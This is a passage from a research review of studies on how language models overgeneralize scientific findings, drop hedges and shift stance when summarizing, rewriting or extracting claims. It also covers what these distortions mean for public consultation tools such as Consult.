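All six models broadened far more conclusions than they narrowed. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and recommend these models for summarizing science. That reading is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries had twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but with only 100 abstracts, this doesn't show that the model had no tendency to generalize.

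The broadened claims often contained words like "suggests" and "may". A check that only looks for missing hedges would therefore pass many of them.

This coding was more consistent than the certainty judgments, because people agree much more easily on whether a verb is in the past tense than on how certain a sentence sounds. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them, and chance-corrected agreement between coders ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

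### Comparing models with expert summaries

For the 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries by specialists writing for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more general than the articles, while the specialists' were not. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

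An odds ratio is easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

If 30% of the specialists' summaries had a generalized conclusion, their odds would be 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives 2.08, which corresponds to a probability of 68%. The models would then generalize a little over twice as often as the specialists, whereas the paper's abstract says nearly five times.

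The comparison covers a narrow range of models. Two thirds of the 600 summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, through different interfaces and repeated runs, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The comparison includes no Claude model, although Claude had come closest to the originals on abstracts.

Newer models have since superseded all ten. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the newer models in their sample mostly generalized more than the older ones, but that trend ended in early 2025 and is a poor guide to today's systems. No one seems to have repeated the full experiment on current models, and the partial evidence on them is mixed.

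Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, gave the paper itself to ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same three prompts, and the broadening did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this result anecdotal, and the test covered only one article. By contrast, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that remove the experimental conditions from a finding and present it as a general conclusion. They did this most when asked to say which of two methods was better or to give an overview of a topic.

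ChatGPT-5 also tended to choose generics in a survey reported in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026). The survey gave people and models four ways to report a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of people. Most people (64%) chose "This study suggests", as did DeepSeek-V3.1 in 56% of its answers. Because the survey tested choices between sentences, it doesn't show how often a newer model broadens claims when summarizing a text.

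### People overstate findings too

Human writers also do some of this. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) cites several studies that found press releases sensationalizing the research they announce. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the media state about 30% of scientific findings more strongly than the original research did.

Scientists sometimes overstate results in their own abstracts. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites a 2010 study that examined a sample of abstracts for trials whose main result was not statistically significant. About 60% of them contained spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the result supports.

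Two comparisons suggest that the models altered claims more than people did. One is with the specialists at *NEJM Journal Watch*, and the other is with journalists who had reported on the same 397 findings. The certainty judge found a change in 23.9% of the journalists' versions, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news-style rewrites. Belem and colleagues warn that the comparison with journalists isn't controlled, because the journalists may have had more context and were writing real articles, while the models had one sentence and an instruction to imitate a newspaper.

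Neither comparison includes university press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate than a specialist summarizing a trial for other doctors. Models could exaggerate more than careful human summarizers but no more than press officers.

Scientific writing itself also seems to have become less tentative. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use, and found that hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Authors using models to polish their abstracts could have caused this drop, but the data can't separate that effect from other changes in the field.

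### When a broader statement is fair

Grawitch mainly objects that Peters and Chin-Yee treat every claim that goes beyond the abstract's wording as an error. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, scientists routinely say what their results mean for people they didn't study, and readers expect a summary to do some of this too. On this view, the models may just be writing a different kind of text from the abstracts the researchers compared them with.

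Some of the paper's examples support this. One abstract reports that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer. DeepSeek's summary attributes the finding to the study and keeps the limit to adults with obesity, but changes "was" to "is". The paper still counts the summary as an overgeneralization, though few readers would feel misled by it.

Other examples are harder to defend. An abstract on the diabetes drug dulaglutide reported that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a claim that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option". That claim omits the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, each of which might matter to a doctor.

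Wording modestly affects how broadly readers interpret a research conclusion. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, 432 people rated how widely conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions ("was") scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones ("is"), and hedged versions scored 0.30 lower. Psychologists and biomedical researchers also interpreted generic versions more narrowly than laypeople did, so the public may read a broader claim into a sentence that one scientist wrote for another.

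Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that generalizing can be useful and sometimes correct, but argue that a user who asks only for a summary should get the text's own conclusions. This argument works better for claim extraction than for summaries, since a list of extracted claims is supposed to report what the author said. If an author writes that a charge reduced traffic in Stockholm, "charges reduce traffic" is a different claim, even though it may well be true and the author may well believe it.

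### Carrying the results over to essays

The experiments give good reason to expect that language models will drop hedges and limits on scope when they extract claims from essays, but the same rates won't apply. Even within science and medicine, the rates vary from 2% to 75% depending on the model, the task and the method of counting.

The paraphrasing task probably makes models look worse than claim extraction would. Its prompt for scientific findings told them to avoid copying phrases from the source, so they had to replace "may" even when it was the right word. An extractor can copy the source's wording, but other instructions, such as making every claim short or verifiable, could also lead it to change that wording.

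Two of the three kinds of broadening, changing past tense to present and adding recommendations, matter less for essays. A claim like "Cloning benefits humanity" is already a present-tense generic, and essayists tend to state their recommendations openly, which leaves fewer for a model to add. A model could still add one when an author describes the harm a policy does but deliberately stops short of calling for its repeal. The third kind, dropping limits like "in some cities" or "for patients who need a transplant", is as much a risk in essays as in abstracts.

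Hedges also serve more varied purposes in essays. A radiologist uses "possible" to describe the evidence, but a columnist who writes "Perhaps it is time to ban cloning" may be making a firm proposal politely. An extractor that drops the "perhaps" may therefore represent the columnist's stance correctly, yet the certainty judge would still count the change as a distortion. Studies of essays would need human readers who know the genre to distinguish politeness from uncertainty.

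Academic writing about society may resemble persuasive texts more closely than medical writing does. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a model rate claims across academic fields and found the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences. Authors who argue about similar subjects may use more hedges, so a model would have more of them to remove.

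The results from repeated rewriting matter for extraction systems that work in stages. Such a system may split a sentence, rewrite each claim to stand alone and merge duplicates before a later model summarizes the list. Each stage could remove a little more of the doubt expressed in an essay, as with the X-ray reports, or most of the loss could occur at the first stage, as with the scientific findings. In the second case, checking the first stage would catch most of the loss.

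Rising certainty is also consistent with the softer political stance of the browser summaries, because a claim can become more certain and less intense at the same time. For example, a model could turn "Cloning is probably indispensable to medicine" into "Cloning is useful to medicine", which is more certain but less enthusiastic.

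## Studies of essays and opinion articles

There is less evidence on persuasive texts than on writing by scientists and radiologists, who hedge carefully but rarely write to win an argument. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies. In one, language models helped people write and revise argumentative essays. In the other, a model reduced nearly 1,500 opinion articles to short lists of arguments, which is essentially claim extraction.

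### Essays written with a model's help

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" They gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to a chatbot (GPT-4o-mini), and the other 45 wrote without one. Among those with access, 28 wrote most of the text themselves and used the chatbot only for ideas or feedback, or not at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

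Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The chatbot could easily have caused this. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, its answer began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". But only access to the chatbot was random, and participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay. Comparing the full randomized groups of 55 and 45 would avoid this problem, but the main result compares only the heavy users with the people who wrote alone.

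Abdulhai and colleagues' questionnaires covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not whether participants thought money leads to happiness. The experiment therefore can't establish their conclusion that the chatbot's essays fail to convey what participants really thought. Heavy users did rate their essays as much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

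### Revising a finished essay

The second experiment is more relevant because it starts with texts that people had already written, as claim extraction does. It used 86 essays from the ArgRewrite-v2 collection. University students wrote them in 2021, before ChatGPT, as newspaper-style opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars. Each student then wrote a second draft after getting feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the ideas.

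One of the grammar edits changed a student's argument. The student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. In Claude's version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason, dropped "perhaps" and added a condition. The new sentence doesn't make sense, since it gives a point in favour of the cars as a reason to wait.

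Abdulhai and colleagues say that such changes of conclusion were frequent, but they don't count them. Instead, they measured how far each essay's embedding moved. For grammar edits, the shift was about 0.01 when the models saw only the essay, and 0.03 to 0.04 when they also saw the expert's feedback. The feedback probably explains much of the increase, because it covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, and so conflicted with the instruction to fix only the grammar.

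The "minimal edits" condition also allowed more change than its name suggests, because its prompt told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Without feedback, Gemini's rewrites moved the essays by 0.35, as measured with a second embedding model, compared with 0.04 for its grammar edits. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.24 and 0.05. The amount of change therefore depended heavily on the instruction.

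None of these distances measures stance. Expanding an essay can produce a large distance without changing its thesis, while reversing one of its reasons may produce only a small one. The evidence on the direction of the changes comes from reading examples, in which the edits tended to make essays more favorable to self-driving cars. In one, GPT-5-mini kept the student's position but replaced a list of four objections with a brief remark that the technology is imperfect. It also deleted the student's concession that both sides make valid points and added that continued deployment was the responsible course.

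### Opinion articles reduced to a thesis and its support

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models argue for a narrower range of positions than people do. They collected 1,039 articles from *The New York Times*' Room for Debate, where several invited writers answered the same question, and 448 longer responses from *Boston Review* forums. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

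To compare the arguments, the researchers first had to extract them. Gemini 3 Flash reduced each text to one main argument and a list of sub-arguments, each a single sentence. It then compared the arguments within each debate in pairs and rated how much they overlapped. An argument counted as unique if no other argument in its group was equivalent to it or strongly overlapped with it:

unique rate = arguments with no match in their group ÷ all arguments in the group

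The researchers adjusted this for groups of different sizes, since an argument is more likely to find a match in a larger group.

In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

For 97 yes-or-no debates, Gemini also labelled the stance of each full text. Human writers took a strong stance in 76.1% of their articles, and the models in 63.4% of theirs. The models were given only the question, so they weren't weakening anybody's opinion. The *Times* chose its contributors and may have preferred people with firm views. The labels are rough, and matched one researcher's on 14 of 20 essays.

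About 7% of the human articles were neutral, which leaves about 17% with a weak stance. The labelling instructions define a weak stance as one that the author meaningfully qualifies, limits in scope or noticeably hedges. An extractor that drops these qualifiers could therefore change the author's stance from weak to strong in roughly one article in six.

Sub-arguments also need to be read with the main argument, because opposing texts sometimes share them. Kim and colleagues compared texts that took strong but opposite stances in 26 debates. On average, 6.5% of the sub-arguments in a human article had a match in an opposing human article, compared with 12.7% for models. A reader who saw only one of these shared sub-arguments couldn't tell which side its author was on.

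### Did anyone check the extraction?

One of the researchers compared the arguments extracted from 30 human-written essays with the original text. All 30 main arguments matched, all 134 sub-arguments were in the text, and no important supporting argument was missing. In a separate check of 50 sub-arguments, 47 corresponded directly to passages in the essays and three were light paraphrases.

This result is encouraging evidence that the extractor can identify the author's thesis. An extractor that got one main argument in ten wrong would have only a 4% chance of getting 30 right in a row. But the check tested only whether each argument was present, not whether it was stated at the right strength. Among sub-arguments, it also covered only those that support the main argument. Kim and colleagues define sub-arguments to include qualifications, yet the prompt asks Gemini only for claims that "develop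 or back" the main argument. A concession does neither, so a list could omit every concession in the essay and still pass.

Some extracted theses kept the writer's concession. One began "While Silicon Valley offers valuable technical skills" and went on to criticise the industry's lack of diversity. A one-sentence thesis can show that a concession matters less than the main point, but splitting it into two atomic claims would lose that relative weight.

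A more general risk arises when a study uses an extractor to measure texts, because the extractor's mistakes can look like facts about the texts. For example, one columnist might want every large city to adopt congestion charging, while another wants this only if the revenue goes to transport. If the extractor drops the condition, the two appear to hold the same view.

This particular mistake would do little harm in *Argument Collapse*, because the overlap rules already count two arguments as a match when they share a core proposal, even if one adds to it. Losing details would also make the human writers look more alike, so it can't easily explain why the models looked so much more repetitive. The gap would be in doubt only if Gemini simplified the models' essays more than the human ones. The 30-essay check can't rule that out because it included no model essays.

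The same mistake would be serious in a study of stance, and later checks might not catch it. Two of the researchers rated 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and Gemini agreed with each of them 93% of the time about whether a pair substantially overlapped. But the researchers were comparing extracted sentences, so they too would miss any condition that Gemini had dropped during extraction.

### What the prompt leaves room for

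*Argument Collapse* prompts for the thesis first, whereas fact-checking prompts often exclude it. Other extractors limit their output in ways that could affect which claims they extract from an essay.

In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had a model divide each speech from debates between AI models into one to four "argument units". The 3,408 speeches produced 13,118 units, an average of 3.85 per speech, so at least 85% of the speeches reached the limit of four. The limit may not have removed much, because the speeches were only four or five sentences long. On a full essay, it would force the extractor to choose among claims, and caveats would be easy to leave out. Lai's format also has fields for the claim, its reasoning, the evidence and the type of argument, but none for conditions or certainty.

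*Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) turns claims in research papers into records with a subject, predicate and object. The predicate must be one of 13 options, such as "outperforms", "improves" or "other". A label shows whether the claim is the authors' own or one they are reporting, so the format keeps some attribution. But "may improve" and "improves" would probably both become "improves". Human annotators also found the options hard to apply. When a paper said that one kind of information "complements well" with another, three annotators chose three different predicates.

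*DxHF* (2025) describes a tool for people who rate chatbot answers. The tool's prompt includes worked examples of how to split a sentence. One example begins "That's why the driver needs to be paying attention", and the first extracted claim is "driver needs to be paying attention", which doesn't show that the author was drawing a conclusion. A model that follows this example would also remove "that's why" from an essay.

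The prompt in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) requires statements to be "totally faithful" to the text but also limits them to one issue. If an author defends congestion charging by comparing it with fuel tax, a model that applies this limit strictly could drop what the author says about fuel tax. The prompt also excludes sentences about the text itself, such as "In sum, we have talked about" the issue. This rule is reasonable, but a model could apply it too broadly and discard a conclusion such as "In sum, the case for charging is strong."

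These predictions are based on the instructions, and some of the losses may be rare in practice. Testing the predictions would require running the same essays through several prompts and comparing the stance in the results.

### Do hedges make an argument stronger?

Removing a hedge changes an author's claim and may also change how convincing the author seems. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, looked for a link between hedging and argument strength in two collections. One has 5,300 debate arguments of at most 36 words each. For each argument, 15 to 17 people judged whether it was good enough to use in a speech, and its score is the share who said yes. The other has 11,567 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind.

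The two collections gave opposite results. In the debate arguments, each additional hedge went with a score about 0.01 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. On ChangeMyView, each additional hedge multiplied the odds of persuading the original poster by 1.03. For a comment with a 50% chance of success, ten more hedges would raise the chance to about 57%:

odds = 1.03¹⁰ = 1.34, so probability = 1.34 ÷ 2.34 = 57%

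Both effects are small, and neither proves causation. Longer comments have room for more hedges and more reasons, so the number of hedges may partly reflect length. The word list is also broad. In one of the paper's examples, about compulsory flu vaccination, "believe" and "should" count as hedges. "Should" is the usual way to make a recommendation, and removing it would distort a claim far more than removing "probably".

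If hedges do have these effects, dropping one from an extracted claim might make the claim seem slightly stronger to a reader, because extracted claims, like the debate arguments, are short, impersonal and separate from any conversation. Someone choosing between two lists of claims could then prefer the less faithful one. On ChangeMyView, by contrast, hedges may help by showing that the writer is open to correction, so a list without them could make a persuasive comment look dogmatic.

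Persing and Ng (2016), in *Modeling Stance in Student Essays*, point out that an author who only somewhat agrees with a proposition argues persuasively by explaining their reservations. If an extractor removes the hedge from the thesis but keeps the reservations, the author seems to argue against their own position.

### Why essays soften and rewrites harden

Heavy chatbot use was associated with more neutral essays, while most of the rewriting experiments in the previous section found that models made texts sound more certain than the originals. The results may differ because the models had different tasks.

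| Texts | What the model started from | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on money and happiness | A question and whatever the participant typed | More neutral essays |
| Answers to *Times* debates | A question | Fewer strong stances than human writers took |
| Essays on self-driving cars | A finished draft | Examples of lost caveats and more favourable conclusions |
| Scientific findings | A finished sentence | Usually more certainty |
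| News articles in browser tools | A finished article | Less political slant |

The first four rows fit this explanation. A model given only a question has to supply a position, often a balanced one. When it is given a finished text, the position is already there, and the model's errors are usually in the qualifiers.

The difference in task probably explains the neutral essays on money, but it can't explain the browser summaries, because those tools started from finished articles and still softened them. It also can't explain GPT-5.4's news-style rewrites of scientific findings, which lost certainty more often than they gained it.

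The studies of essays and the rewriting experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the former measured which side a text took and how strongly, while the latter measured how much certainty it expressed. An essay that declares with complete confidence that money and happiness have a complex relationship would count as neutral in the studies of essays and as certain in the rewriting experiments.

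A better test would give one model the same questions with and without the author's draft, and have the same people judge both sets of essays. The two experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues used different topics, models and measures, so they fall short of this. Still, an extractor always has the author's text, so the drift towards neutral essays is a poor guide to what it will do, and the revisions, rewrites and summaries are more relevant.

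### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published study in which a model splits human-written persuasive essays into atomic claims and the authors or expert readers judge whether the claims still convey each essay's stance. Such a study could exist under different terminology, since researchers also call the task claim decomposition or argument mining.

*Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), a study of how information changes as AI agents pass it on, has the most similar method. It prompts Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to split texts into atomic claims while preserving attribution, conditions, negation and uncertainty wherever they affect the meaning. The model also gives each claim a stance score from 0 (rejection) to 1 (strong support). If a text says that officials made a statement, the score reflects support for the claim that they made it, not whether the writer agrees with them.

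But the texts are news and the agents' own output, and the same model both splits them into claims and scores the claims. If it drops a "probably" from a claim, the score for that claim will be too high and the method won't detect the error. The midpoint of the scale, 0.5, also means "neutral or uncertain", so an author who is sure that the arguments balance out would get the same score as one who has no idea.

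Kim and colleagues have a stance label for each article in 97 debates and a one-sentence thesis extracted from each article, which is most of the data a first study would need. Researchers could label the theses on the same scale and count how often the stance changed. Because the existing labels come from a model, people would have to read at least a sample of the articles and theses.

### Essay collections with human stance labels

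Persing and Ng's collection is the most suitable available. It has 826 essays on 11 topics by university students learning English. Many of the topics combine several propositions. One says that the prison system is outdated, that no civilised society should punish criminals, and that it should rehabilitate them instead. Persing and Ng separated these propositions, which gave 1,593 pairs of an essay and a proposition. For each pair, annotators chose the label they thought the essay's author would have chosen.

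| Label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 885 |
| Agree somewhat | 148 |
| Neutral | 28 |
| Disagree somewhat | 91 |
| Disagree strongly | 416 |
| Never addressed | 25 |

Two annotators labelled 187 of the pairs independently and agreed on 84.5% of them (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76).

Under the instructions, the label depends on the scope of the author's claim. An author who writes that prisons are outdated in many countries is labeled as agreeing only "somewhat" that the prison system is outdated. If an extractor dropped "in many countries", a reader of the extracted claims would probably choose "agree strongly", so comparing the labels would reveal the error.

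Separating the propositions also matters because, in 39% of the essays, the author took opposite sides on different parts of the same topic. A single label for the whole essay, such as "for", "against" or "neither" in Faulkner's earlier collection, would hide an extractor's mistake about one of those parts.

A study using these essays would have to report mild opinions separately, because they make up only 15% of the pairs, close to the 17% in the *Times* articles. If an extractor got every strong opinion right but made all the mild, neutral and unaddressed cases look like strong opinions, its claims would still lead readers to the correct label in 82% of pairs. That is only slightly below the rate at which the two annotators agreed with each other.

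Other collections would suit narrower questions. Researchers could use the "for" and "against" labels in Stab and Gurevych's essays to test whether an extractor keeps concessions separate from the author's main case. ArgRewrite-v2 has two drafts by each student, so they could use it to test whether the extracted claims change when the author's position does. The debate arguments that Quensel and colleagues used have a known side, but at 36 words they contain little to extract.

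None of these collections is known to record how writers would rate their own stance. Persing and Ng's annotators had to infer it, and they may have confused politeness with doubt, especially in essays by people writing in a second language. Researchers collecting new essays could easily avoid this problem by asking writers to mark their position on a scale before they start.

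## Effects on public deliberation

When a language model drops a caveat from a comment, it misrepresents the comment's author. Governments and citizens' assemblies combine thousands of comments, so errors that consistently lean the same way can change what they think the public wants. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for civil servants.

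### From comments to a count

Software that reports on public comments usually starts by extracting short claims from each comment. It then groups similar claims and writes a report about the groups. Talk to the City, an open-source tool, follows roughly these steps with thousands of comments (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*).

Consult, the Incubator's tool, works with themes instead of atomic claims. It finds common themes in the responses, officials edit the list, and a language model assigns one or more themes to each response. A dashboard then shows how often each theme appears. The effect is similar to that of extracting claims, because the dashboard counts a phrase that the respondent didn't write.

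Suppose a city proposes a congestion charge and plans to spend the revenue on general services. The city receives 1,000 comments, and an extractor drops every condition from them.

| What the comment says | Comments | Supports this plan? | After extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce the charge. | 350 | Yes | Yes |
| Introduce the charge, but only if the revenue goes to transport. | 250 | No | Yes |
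| Don't introduce the charge. | 400 | No | No |

Only 35% of the comments support the plan, but the extracted claims show a 60% majority in favor because the same kind of extraction mistake affects a quarter of the comments.

A tick-box question about the proposal would give a count that doesn't depend on extraction. *Consult*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's description of the tool, mentions pie charts of the answers to such questions. It also suggests that analysts could upload written answers to see how many people agreed or disagreed, but this count would depend on how well the model interpreted the answers.

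### How often a rewrite changes the side

The most detailed figures on texts losing their original stance come from a related task, rewriting. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on texts about 13 contested topics. The models were told to improve Twitter posts and to turn single-sentence arguments into posts, keeping the user's voice and meaning. A set of five classifiers then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and a text counted as flipped if its score crossed the midpoint.

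The table gives flip rates for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, and Gemma 3 12B, a small open one.

| Topic | Luna, for → against | Luna, against → for | Gemma, for → against | Gemma, against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism (posts) | 0.9% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 60.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change (posts) | 0.6% | 14.9% | 6.4% | 56.7% |
| Atheism (posts) | 1.5% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 1.3% |
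| Gun control (arguments) | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.2% | 31.6% |
| Death penalty (arguments) | 11.2% | 1.6% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| School uniforms (arguments) | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

Some rewrites clearly reversed the author's stance. One post asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen3-32B turned it into praise for the experience such a woman would bring. Another post sarcastically called cracking summer ice alarming and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model's rewrite presented the alarm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with a call for climate action.

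The flip rates probably include considerable measurement error. The classifiers labelled 82% to 93% of human-written texts correctly, depending on the topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues used only originals that the classifiers had labelled correctly, so any error in labelling a rewrite counts as a flip. The classifiers might also mislabel cheerful texts as supportive. Such errors could easily account for a rate of 4%, but they are unlikely to explain one of 61%.

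Even among posts that stayed on their original side, the strength of the stance changed. Gemma shifted the average towards support on five of the six Twitter topics and towards opposition on the sixth, atheism. Posts that switched sides also tended to move in the direction that the model shifted the other texts. Across models and topics, the shift correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinion the model gave when asked to write its own statement. Belem and colleagues found no such link when they measured certainty in scientific findings.

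An instruction to extract claims gives a model less reason to change a text than an instruction to make a post "more engaging". Tweets also contain more sarcasm and hashtags than replies to a government department. The single-sentence arguments look more like extracted claims, but Luna still reversed the stance of a fifth of the ones that opposed gun control.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

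The effect on a count depends mainly on whether the errors lean one way. Let *s* be the true share of supporters, *a* the share of opponents whom the software records as supporters, and *b* the share of supporters whom it records as opponents:

reported support = s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a

Take 45% support for gun control and Luna's flip rates on that topic:

reported support = 0.45 × 0.9945 + 0.55 × 0.2082 = 0.56

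The losing position now appears to have a comfortable majority. If errors were equally common in both directions, at Luna's average rate of 10.7%, reported support would be 46%. Equal error rates below 50% move a result towards 50% but not past it. On a test set with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, both systems would have the same accuracy, about 89%, so someone who saw only overall accuracy couldn't distinguish a harmless system from one that reverses the result.

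A single line in a prompt can create such a lean. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain posts. They ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half on each side, and used another model to label Grok's 1,170 claims. The claims supported the post's side more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice, by an estimated 24 percentage points. Most of the gap came from a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Consult's code is open source, so outsiders can at least check it for similar instructions.

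### What the model of opinion spread assumes

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ask what happens when people form their opinions by reading rewritten posts. In their model, each person has an opinion between 0 and 1 and updates it repeatedly:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions, as rewritten

The stubbornness λ is the weight that people give to their original opinion. In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion towards a fixed point ν:

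rewritten opinion = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the average opinion finally moves by:

final shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m))

The one-off shift is the change in the average opinion when the AI rewrites everyone's original opinion once. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the final shift is about 1.6 times the one-off shift (0.7 ÷ 0.44). In simulations on a real Twitter network, with rewriting patterns estimated from Gemma's output, the ratio of the final shift to the one-off shift reached 8.9. Such a ratio can be high partly because the one-off shift is small.

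The researchers used a real network but drew the opinions at random. They assumed that people move towards the average of what they read and that anyone who adopts the AI uses it for every post. They didn't measure whether anybody changed their mind. The model also depends on a feedback loop, which an ordinary consultation lacks because respondents write once and don't read each other's extracted claims. It fits a citizens' assembly better, because facilitators summarize views during the discussion and members respond to the summary, so a shift in an early summary could influence what people say in the next round.

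### Whose views a summary leaves out

Zhu and colleagues studied the last step, the report. They asked 3,000 people in the United States for written opinions on ten questions, with 300 people per question. Five models summarized sets of these opinions, which produced 750 summaries. A further 4,500 people, six for each summary, then wrote their own opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

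- how well it represented their opinion
- how informative it was
- how neutral it was
- whether policymakers should use it

They also compared it with a second summary.

This comes closer to a test of stance than most, because each rater knew their own view. But the model hadn't summarized the raters' comments, so a low rating could mean that it had dropped or distorted a view, or that nobody in the original group had expressed it.

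The researchers used 80% of these judgments to train a small judge model. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. On the remaining judgments, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, averaged over the four ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested. The correlation is still moderate, so the judge is better suited to comparing large groups than to deciding whether a summary represents one person.

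To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Every model's summaries represented the writers who said it did less well than everyone else. The gap was as much as 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on a question about how AI will change life. The judge's scale converts eight rating points to a range from 0 to 1, so 0.08 is roughly two thirds of a point on the original five-point scale.

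The researchers repeated the analysis on all ten questions, using software to pick out comments that were unlike the rest. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for comments chosen at random, so chance doesn't explain it, but the judge's training might. The judge was trained on ratings from people whose comments were left out of the summaries they rated, and those summaries would have missed unusual opinions more often than common ones. The judge could therefore have learned to give unusual opinions low scores regardless of the summary's content. Ratings from people whose comments did go into the summary would settle this.

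People can also reasonably disagree about how much space a rare view deserves. A summary of 1,000 comments can fairly give one sentence to a point that ten people made. Leaving the point out may not be fair, but the score doesn't distinguish omission from brief mention.

The paper's introduction lists sensitivity to comment order among the models' weaknesses, but the test in its appendix doesn't support this. Two models summarized lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and the summaries represented comments near the start, middle and end about equally well, with no consistent trend. The test checked only whether comments in some positions were represented better than others, so shuffling the list might still change a summary's content.

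### What the official evaluations test

The largest published evaluation of Consult used a consultation on reforms to disability benefits. Over two phases, 125 reviewers checked the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 answers. An F1 score measures the agreement between Consult and the reviewers by combining, for each answer, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted.

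The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tests a similar system, built with the Alan Turing Institute. It includes a blind test, in which the human analysts never saw the tool's output. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports an earlier evaluation of Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures.

| Comparison | Did the people see the tool's themes? | F1 |
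|---|---|---|
| Consult and a reviewer, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Two reviewers, disability benefits | Yes | 0.71 |
| Consult and reviewers, Scottish consultation | Yes | 0.76 |
| Transport tool and analysts, blind | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool and reviewers, live | Yes | 0.93 |

The Incubator for AI emphasizes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. The design makes this result likely. Both reviewers started from Consult's answer, so a reviewer disagreed with Consult only after editing that answer, but the two reviewers could disagree if either made an edit. If each left 73% of answers unchanged, as reviewers did in the larger phase, and their edits were unrelated, only 53% of answers would be left unchanged by both. The reviewers' answers matched 65% of the time. Reviewers also spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer, which leaves little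 time to question a plausible theme.

The transport tool also scored higher when reviewers edited its output (0.93) than in the blind test (0.75). The two tests used different questions, so seeing the output may not explain the whole difference. Even the blind mapping test began with themes that people had written. Errors can build up when a model also writes the themes. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which the best score under those conditions was 0.45.

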